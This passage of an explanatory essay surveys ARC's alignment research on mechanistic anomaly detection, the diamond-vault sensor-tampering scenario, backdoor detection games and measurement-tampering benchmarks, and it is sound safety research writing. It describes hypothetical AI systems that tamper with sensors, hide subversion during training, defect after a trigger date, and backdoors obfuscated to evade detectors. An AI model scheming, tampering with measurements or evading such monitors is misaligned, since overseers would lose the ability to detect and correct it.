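| 1 if $x > 3$, otherwise 0 | $0.00135/T$ | $0.00002/T$ |

The gain is modest for a ReLU and large for the rare event. The true chance that $x$ exceeds 3 is 0.135%. With a thousand samples, averaging is typically off by about 0.12 percentage points, nearly as much as the chance itself, while the fitted curve is off by about 0.014 percentage points.

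Winer says that nothing deep is happening here. The samples determine the curve, and the rest is an ordinary calculation of the kind ARC already works on. But the gain depends on knowing the shape of the curve. If $x$ instead follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the chance of exceeding 3 is about 0.72%. With more samples, the bell-curve method would still converge to 0.135%, while plain averaging would converge to the correct value. This is a serious concern for ARC, because the failures it most wants to predict are rare.

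A bell curve is too simple to describe real inputs, so Winer suggests passing random numbers through a generative diffusion model, the kind of network that turns noise into realistic images. This resembles the generator that the commenter proposed in 2025. Matolcsi had objected that the generator would need explaining too, but Winer accepts black-box methods for learning about the data, so the generator can stay unexplained as long as it is accurate.

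In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that ARC will have to describe the real world with hypotheses it learns from data, and that those hypotheses have to hold up in new situations. ARC therefore still faces the question of how machine learning generalises, but for a description of the data instead of an agent that may have goals of its own.

As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time thinking concretely about any of this. Winer wrote that in the preceding months the problem had gone from one ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions ARC hadn't got around to.

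### Tools, people and other AIs

A model's success can also depend on things outside it. If a model solves problems by running Python code, the explanation has to include the fact that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, the explanation has to cover what is on the web and how people behave. Analyzing the weights can't supply all of this information. ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much about these things as the model has learned.

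Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining what really happens. An explanation that relies only on the model's beliefs seems to show why the model *expects* to succeed, not why it succeeds. Christiano answers that ARC wants to explain the actual success. The explanation includes facts about the environment, such as "the calculator gives accurate results", which ARC would learn from data like any others. That clarifies what ARC is trying to explain, but a web search or a conversation with a person will be much harder to describe than a calculator.

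Human behavior is a further difficulty, because we usually explain what people do by their goals. For example, Matolcsi expects to find food in the shop in the morning because it has fairly competent employees whose job is to stock the shelves. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, and that ARC's explanations will therefore have to include some steps like this.

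But too many such steps would bring back the teleological explanation that Christiano rejected in 2022, which fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. ARC can avoid this kind of explanation for the AI itself by deriving the AI's behaviour from its computation. The problem returns if the AI hires people or designs another AI to do the job. If ARC explains these helpers' behaviour only by saying that they competently pursue the goal, it can't tell whether they do so by legitimate means.

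Christiano agrees about the danger. An AI that builds another AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and ARC can't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors. ARC can only try to give it good techniques, as it does for human researchers. This limits what ARC claims to offer but leaves open how much an explanation may rely on the goals of others. The danger also weakens Winer's reason for trusting samples of the environment, which is that nature isn't trying to fool anyone. A helper might be, and so might another AI whose training rewarded it for looking good.

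### One explanation for many questions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it for particular tasks. ARC wants to build its explanation alongside training, so ARC has to start during pretraining, before there is any diamond or vault to ask about.

In 2025, ARC's answer was to explain why the model gets a low loss at predicting text. The explanation would have to be general enough to turn easily, during later training, into an explanation of a specific behaviour, such as why the AI's plans lead to the camera showing a diamond. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory. Pretraining gives a model general abilities that developers can turn into specific ones with limited extra work, and the same might be true of explanations. He still found the prospect very daunting.

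Christiano's newer estimators would make much of this conversion unnecessary. The explanation $\pi$ describes the structure of the model rather than the reason for any one behaviour, so the same $\pi$ would work for a question about text and a question about the diamond, plus perhaps a few bits of advice. Later training changes the weights, so $\pi$ has to change too, but ARC already needs to update it step by step. Whether a single explanation can serve so many purposes is an empirical question.

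ARC plans to start with networks in purely computational settings. Christiano expects that if the plan fails on real data, it will probably fail there too. If it works there, he thinks ARC could test its ideas about real data pretty quickly. In 2025, Matolcsi gave the full agenda roughly a 0% chance of success, while people at ARC usually said 10–20%. He worried that algorithmic tasks would sidestep the questions he cared about most. Still, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and it would give him hope for networks that learn from real data. An explanation of networks for a single task, such as finding the second-largest number, would change his mind much less.

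## How would an explanation show that a model is acting for an unusual reason?

If the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had an explanation of why a network so often predicts that the diamond will look safe, it would still have to check whether the same explanation covers the network's next prediction. In a November 2022 post for ARC, Christiano called this task mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and sketched a way to do it.

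Let $f$ be a function that runs the network and measures some property of its output, such as whether the diamond will appear safe. People also prepare a trusted dataset $D$, in which they are confident that the diamond appears safe only because it is safe. On $D$, the value of $f$ varies around its average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and the explanation accounts for this variation. Then a new input $x^*$ arrives. How much of the difference

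$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the usual reasons, and how much from something new?

Ordinary anomaly detection is simpler because it only checks whether an input looks unusual. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, Mark Xu gave the example of a factory that measures every widget it makes and throws out any that are several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) should flag an input only when the network gets from that input to its output in an unusual way. If a network has learned to add and is given larger numbers than it has ever seen, MAD should not flag them, because the network is still using the same method. MAD should also flag an ordinary input if the network processes it in an abnormal way.

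### Leaving out whatever one can

Christiano starts with a simplified case in which the explanation is a list of $N$ separate reasons. Only one operates at a time, and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$ on the trusted data. Some reasons may be bad, because even careful preparation of the data might let a little tampering through. Nobody knows which ones are bad, but the people who prepared the data can be confident that the total probability of the bad reasons is at most a small number $\varepsilon$.

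A set $S$ of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(p_1 + \cdots + p_N).$$

The test for a new input is to measure how much of the behaviour each plausibly good set of reasons explains, and use the lowest result, which is deliberately pessimistic. The set of all the good reasons is certain to be among the candidates, so if tampering caused the behaviour, at least one candidate will fail to explain it.

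Suppose that in 60% of trusted cases nobody comes near the vault, in 39% the lock keeps a thief out, and in 1% the cause is something else, X. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a plausibly good set of reasons has to account for at least 98% of cases. Only two sets do: the first two reasons together (99%) and all three (100%).

| Reason at work on the new input | Explained without X | Explained by the full list | Lowest |
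|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The lock holds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rule therefore flags any input on which X has an effect. The owner wants this if X is a faked video. But X could also be a guard dog that occasionally scares off a thief, and the rule would flag that too, because the only property of X it uses is its rarity.

$\varepsilon$ has to be at least as large as the share of tampering. If X accounted for 3% of cases and the lock for 37%, only the full list would reach the required 98%, so the rule would accept X as normal. But if $\varepsilon$ is much larger than that share, the rule can leave out common reasons as well. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, "nobody comes" is enough by itself, and the rule raises the alarm every time the lock stops someone.

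False alarms also become more common when a behaviour has many small causes. If fifty harmless reasons each account for 2% of the behaviour, an explanation can leave out any one of them when $\varepsilon = 0.02$, so the rule flags every input. Christiano's example has a billion equally important reasons and an $\varepsilon$ of one billionth. He considered this kind of false alarm mild and manageable. One could clean the data further to allow a smaller $\varepsilon$, or ask the AI for a range of plans that work for roughly the same mix of reasons as in the trusted data. It would be unremarkable if one plan in fifty relied on a particular reason, but suspicious if all fifty did.

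This rule depends on what counts as a part of an explanation. If one could include or exclude individual cases at will, as a trained classifier might, one could take the full explanation and exclude only the new input. The rest would still explain all the trusted data but not the new input, so the rule would flag every new input. Christiano therefore wants choosing a subset to be like picking terms from a sum. Dropping "the lock holds" would then remove it from every case, which would make the explanation of the trusted data worse.

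In cumulant propagation, the parts of a real network's explanation won't be separate reasons, but might be the terms that carry a variance or a covariance from one step of the computation to the next. One would delete some of these terms, check that the rest still account for $1-\varepsilon$ of the variation on the trusted data, and see how much of $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the remaining terms explain. ARC's 2024 paper on heuristic estimators gives a semi-formal account of using explanations this way, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a guide to how ARC's projects fit together.

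In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Charlie Steiner worried that a detector this sophisticated sounded like a second AI, which might need a third AI to watch it. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. Finding an explanation, and finding a subset of it that leaves out the new behaviour, are both searches whose results a computer can check. The check makes it hard for a false result to be accepted, but a search can still fail to find what it is looking for. If it misses the subset that leaves out tampering, the tampering will be classed as normal.

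### The first robbery

A change in circumstances causes a worse problem than a rare guard dog does. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted data. In the network's model of the world, the diamond can appear safe because no thief came, because a clever defence stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. The absence of thieves explains all the trusted data, so the rule can leave out the other two reasons. When the AI stops its first real thief, it then sets off the same alarm as if it had tampered with the sensors.

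The commenter Vaniver thought that this was the typical case. People want powerful AI to do things like cure a currently incurable cancer, and no patient in the trusted data recovered because of such a cure. In the interview with Filan, Xu illustrated the difficulty with a meteor that is about to hit the Earth. Two AIs both do something unprecedented, one to deflect the meteor and the other to rebel while the humans are distracted.

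Christiano had some partial answers. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman, since it could carry out plans too complicated for people to follow, as long as the diamond stayed on camera in the familiar way. For deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag new situations and have people look at them. But he put most weight on narrowing down which things have to happen for the usual reason. He told Vaniver that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for that reason. Likewise, the owner of the vault cares that the picture on the screen comes from a diamond, regardless of how the AI keeps the diamond there.

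Christiano thinks there is no way to express this with only one sensor. The causes form a single chain from the defence to the diamond to the camera, and nothing marks the diamond as the link that matters. A second sensor adds a second chain, which meets the first at the diamond.

Xu gives the example of a camera and a scale used to detect a diamond. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor shows a diamond about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would show one in 25% of cases. They do so in 50% because the same diamond affects both sensors, and any decent explanation of the trusted data has to include this shared cause.

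Each sensor may also misfire. If each does so independently one time in a thousand, both misfire together one time in a million. An explanation can assume they never misfire together and still cover all but about a millionth of the cases in which both sensors show a diamond. But on an input where someone has manipulated both sensors, the same assumption leaves the whole result unexplained.

The repaired rule uses this difference. As before, it looks for a subset of the explanation that covers nearly all the trusted data but does not explain why both sensors show a diamond on the new input. Now the subset must also explain each sensor's reading *separately* on that input.

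- If the AI has built a wall that stopped a thief, the subset has to include the wall, since otherwise it can't explain the camera. It also has to include the diamond's joint effect on both sensors, since the trusted data requires that. It is then forced to explain the joint result, and the rule raises no alarm.
- If someone has tampered with both sensors, the subset can include the effect on the camera and the effect on the scale, but leave out the fact that they occur together. The joint result remains unexplained, and the rule raises the alarm.

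An explanation can account for A and for B without accounting for "A and B", though Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd. It is possible because the explanation is a statistical calculation, which can include the averages of A and B while treating their covariance as zero.

| Why the vault looks safe | Original rule | Two-sensor rule |
|---|---|---|
| No thief comes | Normal | Normal |
| A new defence stops a thief | Flagged | Normal |
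| Someone tampers with both sensors | Flagged | Flagged |

Xu also gave an example in which the choice of rule changes what the AI does. A robber is coming, and the AI can flip any of five levers at a cost of \$1 each. Flipping the first three builds a wall. The fourth makes one sensor show a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other sensor. An AI whose only goal is for both sensors to show a diamond will flip the last two, because that costs \$2 rather than \$3. The two-sensor rule would reject that plan and accept the wall.

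Filan pointed out that if a capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, that wish is a common cause of both readings, just as a real diamond would be. Xu replied that an explanation has to include the AI's actual actions, and that the AI still has to deal with each sensor in turn, but called this part of the idea "a bit confusing". A fake diamond of the right weight seems even harder to catch, because one object fools both sensors. The rule could still catch it if the network represents fakes and real diamonds with different variables. If the network uses one variable for both, such as "diamond-like thing on the scale", both readings trace back to that variable and the fake passes.

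The sensors that define what an AI should do also change. An AI improves them when it makes electronics more reliable or helps people concentrate. Xu proposed updating the definition slowly. If someone adds a sixth camera, the definition of "safe" still refers to the first five until people have used those five to collect a new trusted dataset that includes the sixth.

In 2022 Christiano thought the two-sensor repair was plausible for simple explanations like cumulant propagation. ARC had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

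### Nanobots and drills

Matolcsi doubted that anyone could correctly separate usual explanations from unusual ones. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Nothing like this happened in the trusted data. He found it hard to believe that a detector would count the AI's defense as the usual explanation and still flag tampering as an anomaly.

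Others at ARC agreed that a detector with only trusted examples would raise false alarms in cases like this, but they disagreed with Matolcsi about how strange a case would have to be. He feared constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while they expected that it would take something more outlandish. The answer depends on how finely an explanation is divided into parts. A new drill would look like an anomaly if each kind of drill had its own part, but not if a single part covered "the door withstands drilling". Matolcsi pointed out that it is hardly meaningful to argue about this without an algorithm, and ARC had nothing close to one. Hilton, replying under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false alarms in MAD among the objections that concerned him most.

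### A model that always wanted power

Deceptive alignment poses the opposite problem, because the reason for a betrayal may be too familiar. Filan suggested an AI whose training ends on day 40. Every day it checks the date, behaves well if it is earlier than day 50, and otherwise tries to take over. The AI runs the same check on day 50 as it did during training, so its reason for trying to take over might not look unusual.

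Xu answered that any explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result in training. On day 50 the result is different, so the explanation no longer applies. A detector could then raise the alarm without knowing what the AI was about to do.

Vikrant Varma had similarly objected, in the comments under the 2022 post, that a deceptive model's scheming also causes its behaviour in training and is therefore part of the normal explanation. Christiano's reply relies on being allowed to leave out parts of the explanation. Suppose the model decides each time whether to tell the truth, and in training always decides to. A subset of the explanation that replaces this deliberation with a fixed "yes" covers the trusted data just as well. That subset doesn't cover lying, so the rule flags the model's first lie.

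Matolcsi was not convinced, arguing that a schemer always does whatever will help it gain power, so it betrays people for the same reason it used to be nice. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to avoid false alarms, it may also cover the betrayal.

Christiano's rule seems to withstand the simplest version of this objection, because one plausibly good subset that leaves out the pursuit of power is enough for the betrayal to count as unusual. But Matolcsi added that the model might already have been committing small, invisible acts of subversion during training, in which case its decision to behave would not be constant. If these acts made up more than $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour, any good subset would have to include the deliberation, and the betrayal could count as normal.

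The reply to Varma also causes false alarms. If the rule can treat anything that was constant in training as fixed, it will flag any change in such a thing, even when the change is harmless. Xu gave the example of a model trained only on dates before 2023 and then used in 2024.

Xu therefore separated out an easier task, in which new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. One would collect, say, a million trusted cases, list every mechanism that occurs in them, and flag any case that involves a mechanism not on the list. People would inspect the flagged cases and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. Xu expected a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because any mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared in the trusted cases.

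This is true of any single mechanism, but there may be many rare ones. If a thousand mechanisms had each appeared exactly once among the million cases, the standard statistical estimate would be that about one in a thousand new cases involves a mechanism not on the list. People might still be able to inspect that many cases.

A detector that could do only this easier task would still be useful against some deceptive models. When it caught one, the developer could shut the model down and train it on the flagged case. Christiano noted that this wouldn't be enough if even a short shutdown could be catastrophic, or if people couldn't judge the flagged case. Xu said in 2023 that the most likely outcome was getting nothing from the approach, but expected that if it did work, it would also work for new kinds of situation.

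### Checking a fast model against a slow one

Many of these disputes arise because nobody has defined "unusual". ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, which *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes as an alternative to MAD for cases where researchers have a formal specification of what they want the model to reveal.

As Matolcsi explained it, the specification can be a trusted model $T$ that takes a very long time to answer. Developers train a much faster model $U$ to give the same answers, but $U$ may be a schemer that agrees with $T$ only until it is deployed. The task is to notice when $U$ gives a different answer than $T$ would, without running $T$ and in about the time it takes to run $U$.

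An anomaly is now simply a disagreement. The task isn't obviously impossible, because $U$ learned to solve the same problems as $T$, so the right answer may be somewhere in $U$'s computation. Matolcsi had what he called a vague understanding that ARC would look for parts of $U$ that play the same role as parts of $T$.

He was very pessimistic about finding them. Let $T$ be minimax, an algorithm that finds the best chess move by examining every possible continuation, and let $U$ be a strong chess network. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's neurons to parts of minimax's enormous search. He saw a similar gap between a model that writes out long chains of reasoning and one that answers immediately. If the models can also search the web or consult people, why they agree will depend partly on what the web contains, which brings back the problem of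 empirical regularities. He concluded that a slow, reliable model would hardly help, although he thought most of ARC's theoretical work in his time had assumed something like it.

Estimating a chess program's chance of winning, as Christiano suggested under *Returning to ARC*, would avoid the need to match neurons to minimax. But the estimate would have to be more efficient than playing many games, and ARC can't yet produce one that is.

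### Half-finished tampering

While Matolcsi was at ARC, its proposal for distinguishing tampering from harmless novelty relied on a peculiarity of tampering, that it looks incoherent if someone does only half of it.

Suppose two cameras watch the diamond, and an honest AI protects it with a long series of actions. If we delete half of those actions, the door may stay unlocked and a thief may take the diamond, but both cameras would then agree that the vault is empty. Now suppose the AI lets the diamond be stolen and tampers with both cameras so that they still show it. If we delete the actions that tampered with one camera, that camera shows an empty vault while the other still shows a diamond. So one could use the predictor to check what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its actions, and reject the plan if any selection of actions made the cameras disagree.

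This resembles the two-sensor repair, and Matolcsi thought that the repair was its precursor. Both make use of the fact that a tamperer has to fool each sensor. The newer version doesn't need a list of usual reasons, so a nanobot defence should pass. He called it a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he saw several problems:

- **It may not need explanations.** One could delete parts of the plan at random, or add noise to the network's activations, and look for contradictions. Matolcsi thought such experiments were very promising, but he didn't see what they had to do with the rest of ARC's agenda.
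- **There are too many selections to try.** A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. This worried him less, because an efficient search might find the revealing ones.
- **The AI could delegate.** If it hires people to doctor the cameras, removing half of the hiring probably means that no tampering happens at all, and the picture stays consistent.
- **The thief may tamper too.** An honest AI would then have to defend every camera. Without half of its actions, the thief gets to some cameras and not others, so the picture is incoherent and the rule rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

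One response to the problem of delegation is to delete parts of the explanation rather than actions. The explanation would include "the hired people will doctor camera one" and "the hired people will doctor camera two", and deleting either would produce a contradiction. But the explanation of an honest plan also has parts, such as the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the rest of the explanation would stay coherent without it. He said he might have misunderstood the proposal, but as far as he knew, nobody at ARC had worked out how to do the deletions.

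### Where the idea stood in 2026

In 2022 Ramana Kumar commented that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would be a model that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies, but no such model can exist if "knowing" the diamond is gone just means that the usual explanation fails. Christiano disagreed, because one can look for a model that plainly treats two mechanisms differently even though no heuristic argument distinguishes them. He was eager for a concrete example but thought it plausible that none exists. ARC could also test the method on real cases of tampering once it had a way to find explanations.

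Christiano's answer is reasonable, but both kinds of test need a definition of a heuristic argument, and ARC still lacks a complete one. Winer's June 2026 overview for ARC is blunter than Kumar was. If MAD worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way that its developer didn't intend. But the idea lacks a precise conjecture, and no serious evidence supports it. Winer "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic, though work on the idea is mostly on hold.

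Other researchers have kept working on the problem without heuristic arguments. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) keeps Christiano's trusted dataset, but compares a new input with the trusted ones by measuring how much the model's outputs on them depend on the same weights.

Christiano hasn't given up on the idea either. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that explanations should help developers define training objectives in terms of what *causes* the patterns people observe. Training could then reward a model for keeping a diamond in the vault rather than for producing a picture of one. He refers readers to his old post for the intuition and says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck.

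Christiano also thinks ARC could make a lot of progress before it needs MAD. One could ask an estimator how likely it is that people investigating an incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. If the model could hide the evidence, one could ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks such answers would provide most of what ARC wants, though they would be "far from bulletproof". For a deception that no investigation would uncover, ARC would still need a way to refer to the diamond itself.

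## Can two mechanisms with the same output be told apart in practice?

MAD can work only if a network does something different for a safe diamond than for a faked one, and a computer can find the difference. Christiano made this assumption explicit in ARC's December 2022 post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. He conjectured that whenever a model can reach the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, there is a fast way to tell which one it used on a given input. He called this ARC's "plan A", but gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of it is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

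He knew of no counterexample, but this reassured him only a little. The conjecture covers every possible computation, so it has consequences for number theory and physics as well as for neural networks. Nobody has defined "clearly different" either, so anyone could dismiss a counterexample by saying the two mechanisms weren't clearly different.

If the conjecture is false, ARC has a worse problem than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the original vault problem, an honest reporter exists, and the difficulty is getting training to select it over the human simulator. If no fast test separates the two mechanisms, there is no honest reporter to find. Even with perfect labels for every training example, gradient descent would not find a network that answers correctly on new inputs. Interpretability wouldn't help, because someone could understand every step of the predictor's computation and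 still have no practical way to tell whether a plan works by tampering.

In that situation the predictor wouldn't "know", in ARC's informal sense, that the diamond was gone. Christiano was wary of concluding from this that alignment hadn't failed while "knowledge" remains so vague, because an AI that chose its plans with such a predictor could still disempower humanity.

### Primes and their impostors

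ARC's best candidate for a hard case is the Fermat primality test. To test a number $n$, one picks a random smaller number $a$, computes $a^n$, and checks whether dividing by $n$ leaves a remainder of $a$. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when $n$ has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, Sutherland notes that $341 = 11 \times 31$ passes with $a = 2$ but fails with $a = 3$.

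But $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ passes for every $a$, as *Primes — Probably*, a section of an online textbook, points out. It is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that always passes. A number $n$ always passes if it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for every prime $p$ that divides $n$. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it through a series of coincidences, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

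In the analogy, a number passing the test corresponds to the cameras showing a diamond, a prime to a real diamond, and a Carmichael number to a faked one. Below one billion there are about 51 million primes and only 646 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tries numbers at random will almost never find a Carmichael number. But a computer searching for a number that passes the test and also has some property that is rare among primes and common among composites may well return one, just as a search for plans that produce good video may return a plan that involves tampering.

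The Miller–Rabin test catches 561 with a small addition. If $a^{n-1}$ leaves remainder 1, then $a^{(n-1)/2}$ is a square root of 1, and for a prime the only square roots of 1 are $1$ and $-1$. As long as the result is 1, one keeps halving the exponent. With $a = 2$,

$$2^{560} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{280} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{140} \equiv 67 \pmod{561}.$$

Since 67 is a square root of 1 but is neither $1$ nor $-1$, 561 can't be prime.

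A fast test separates primes from Carmichael numbers, so the example doesn't refute the conjecture. But it shows how someone could have the weak test without finding a stronger one. The extra step isn't apparent from the Fermat test, and mathematicians had no robust fast test until the 1970s. An automatic method for strengthening the Fermat test would have had to discover something number theorists had missed, without using any facts about numbers.

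ARC would be satisfied if one could describe a stronger test as a short edit to the Fermat test, such as "randomise these parts". If the edit took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding it should be about as easy as learning the Fermat test was. Christiano had no such edit, but he thought the most likely source was AKS, another strong test, which replaces the number $a$ with the expression $a + X$ and checks whether $(a+X)^n$ equals $a + X^n$.

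The analogy with cameras may also be poor. Being prime is something like a bare fact about a number, with little internal structure, whereas a diamond has a place, a weight and a history. A model that confused real and faked diamonds, as the Fermat test confuses primes with the composites that pass it, would have very little understanding of what a diamond is. One of ARC's fallback plans was to define this kind of understanding, then check that a model has it before relying on any detector.

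Another fallback was to use AI systems to help make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the job honestly is easier than fooling them. But Christiano still didn't want safety to depend on sensors alone.

### A game with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. Whether someone who has the model and an input can tell if the input is a trigger is a narrower version of ARC's question. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalises this question as a game. The game uses functions that take $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, all from some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as decision trees of limited size.

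1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

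The defender has a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from $D$. Guessing wins half the time.

The attacker has to choose $f$ before learning the trigger, because otherwise the defender might be unable to detect a backdoor even in very simple functions. Suppose each function in $\mathcal{F}$ outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on it and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other input. The backdoored function $f^*$ would then output 0 on the trigger, as it does on all but one input, so the defender would have nothing to detect.

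With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ means $d\,\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Detection is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/d$, the attacker can spread $D$ over $d$ such inputs and flip the output on one of them, and the result is as ordinary a member of $\mathcal{F}$ as the function it replaced.

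The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender runs the function on a random sample of inputs, then uses a learning algorithm to predict from the results what it should output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the actual output. Each sample must be large enough to learn from, but small enough that it will probably miss the inputs on which $f^*$ is wrong. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, samples of 200,000 inputs let the defender win more than 99.8% of games.

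The learning algorithm behind this result takes exponential time. If $\mathcal{F}$ has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues also construct an example, which they admit is contrived, of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Its functions look random, and no fast algorithm can learn them. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no function close enough to $f$ to use as a backdoor.

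### Where defence fails

If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) both exist, then no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even when the backdoor changes the output on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and scrambles the program that computes it. To add the backdoor, the attacker takes a modified key that works everywhere except at $x^*$, writes the wrong answer for $x^*$ directly into the program, and scrambles the result. A defender with unlimited computing time would win almost every game, because $\varepsilon$ is far smaller than $1/d$.

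This doesn't quite refute the 2022 conjecture, because a fast test for the trigger exists. Anyone who knows $x^*$ can compare an input with it. But the defender has no fast way to find that test by studying the circuit. ARC needs to find its tests, so for its purposes the result is nearly as bad as a counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that training would leave a network obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger, which fits ARC's plan to follow a model through training.

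### Reading the mechanism

Decision trees have a quicker defence that doesn't involve learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following a branch for each result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to look at the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. A leaf reached after $k$ checks covers a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf. An ordinary tree of limited size rarely sends a random input to such a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more checks.

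The paper calls such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its output on this one input. It takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. ARC wants this sort of detector for neural networks, but the idea is hard to extend even to logical formulas. One natural approach, looking for a gate that receives an unlikely combination of inputs, can fail. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. The backdoor shows up only after one rearranges the formula into an equivalent one, part of which is true on just one input in $2^{n-1}$. So a detector may have to rewrite a computation before it can find anything odd in it.

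ARC studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with $f$ as a cooperative model and $f^*$ as one that turns uncooperative on some input that is rare in training. The analogy is imperfect because the backdoor trigger is chosen at random, and nothing forces a deceptive model to turn uncooperative on a randomly chosen input. Christiano and colleagues therefore find defences based on relearning unsatisfying, since the worry is that learning produced the deception and relearning may produce it again. They expect a mechanistic defence to transfer better if it can spot how the model detects that it is in training, but they had few examples of such defences.

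### Tampering with measurements

Researchers outside ARC have tried the task on actual language models. Their detectors don't use heuristic arguments; most look for statistical oddities in a model's activations. The results are therefore better evidence about how hard the task is than about ARC's method.

The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If its scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of anomalies at an AUROC of 0.95 means flagging about 15% of normal cases. At 0.76, it means flagging about 60%.

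The first benchmark came from Redwood Research. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements of some fact. One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents seem as shiny as a diamond, seem as hard as one, and include the word "Diamond" when printed. In a fake positive, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, for instance because the code has replaced the vault's printed description.

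The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. They then tried to make it detect the fakes, using true labels only for an easy, trusted part of the data.

| Question | Model (weights) | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | Codegen (350 million) | 0.97 | Four methods beat simple baselines |
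| Will the AI in a story reach its profit target? | Pythia (1.4 billion) | 0.92 | The best method beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a given condition? | MPT (7 billion) | 0.84 | The best method beats the baselines but is far from the ceiling |
| Is a program correct, or does it only pass its tests? | Codegen (2 billion) | 0.77 | No method beats the baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to it on the diamond task.

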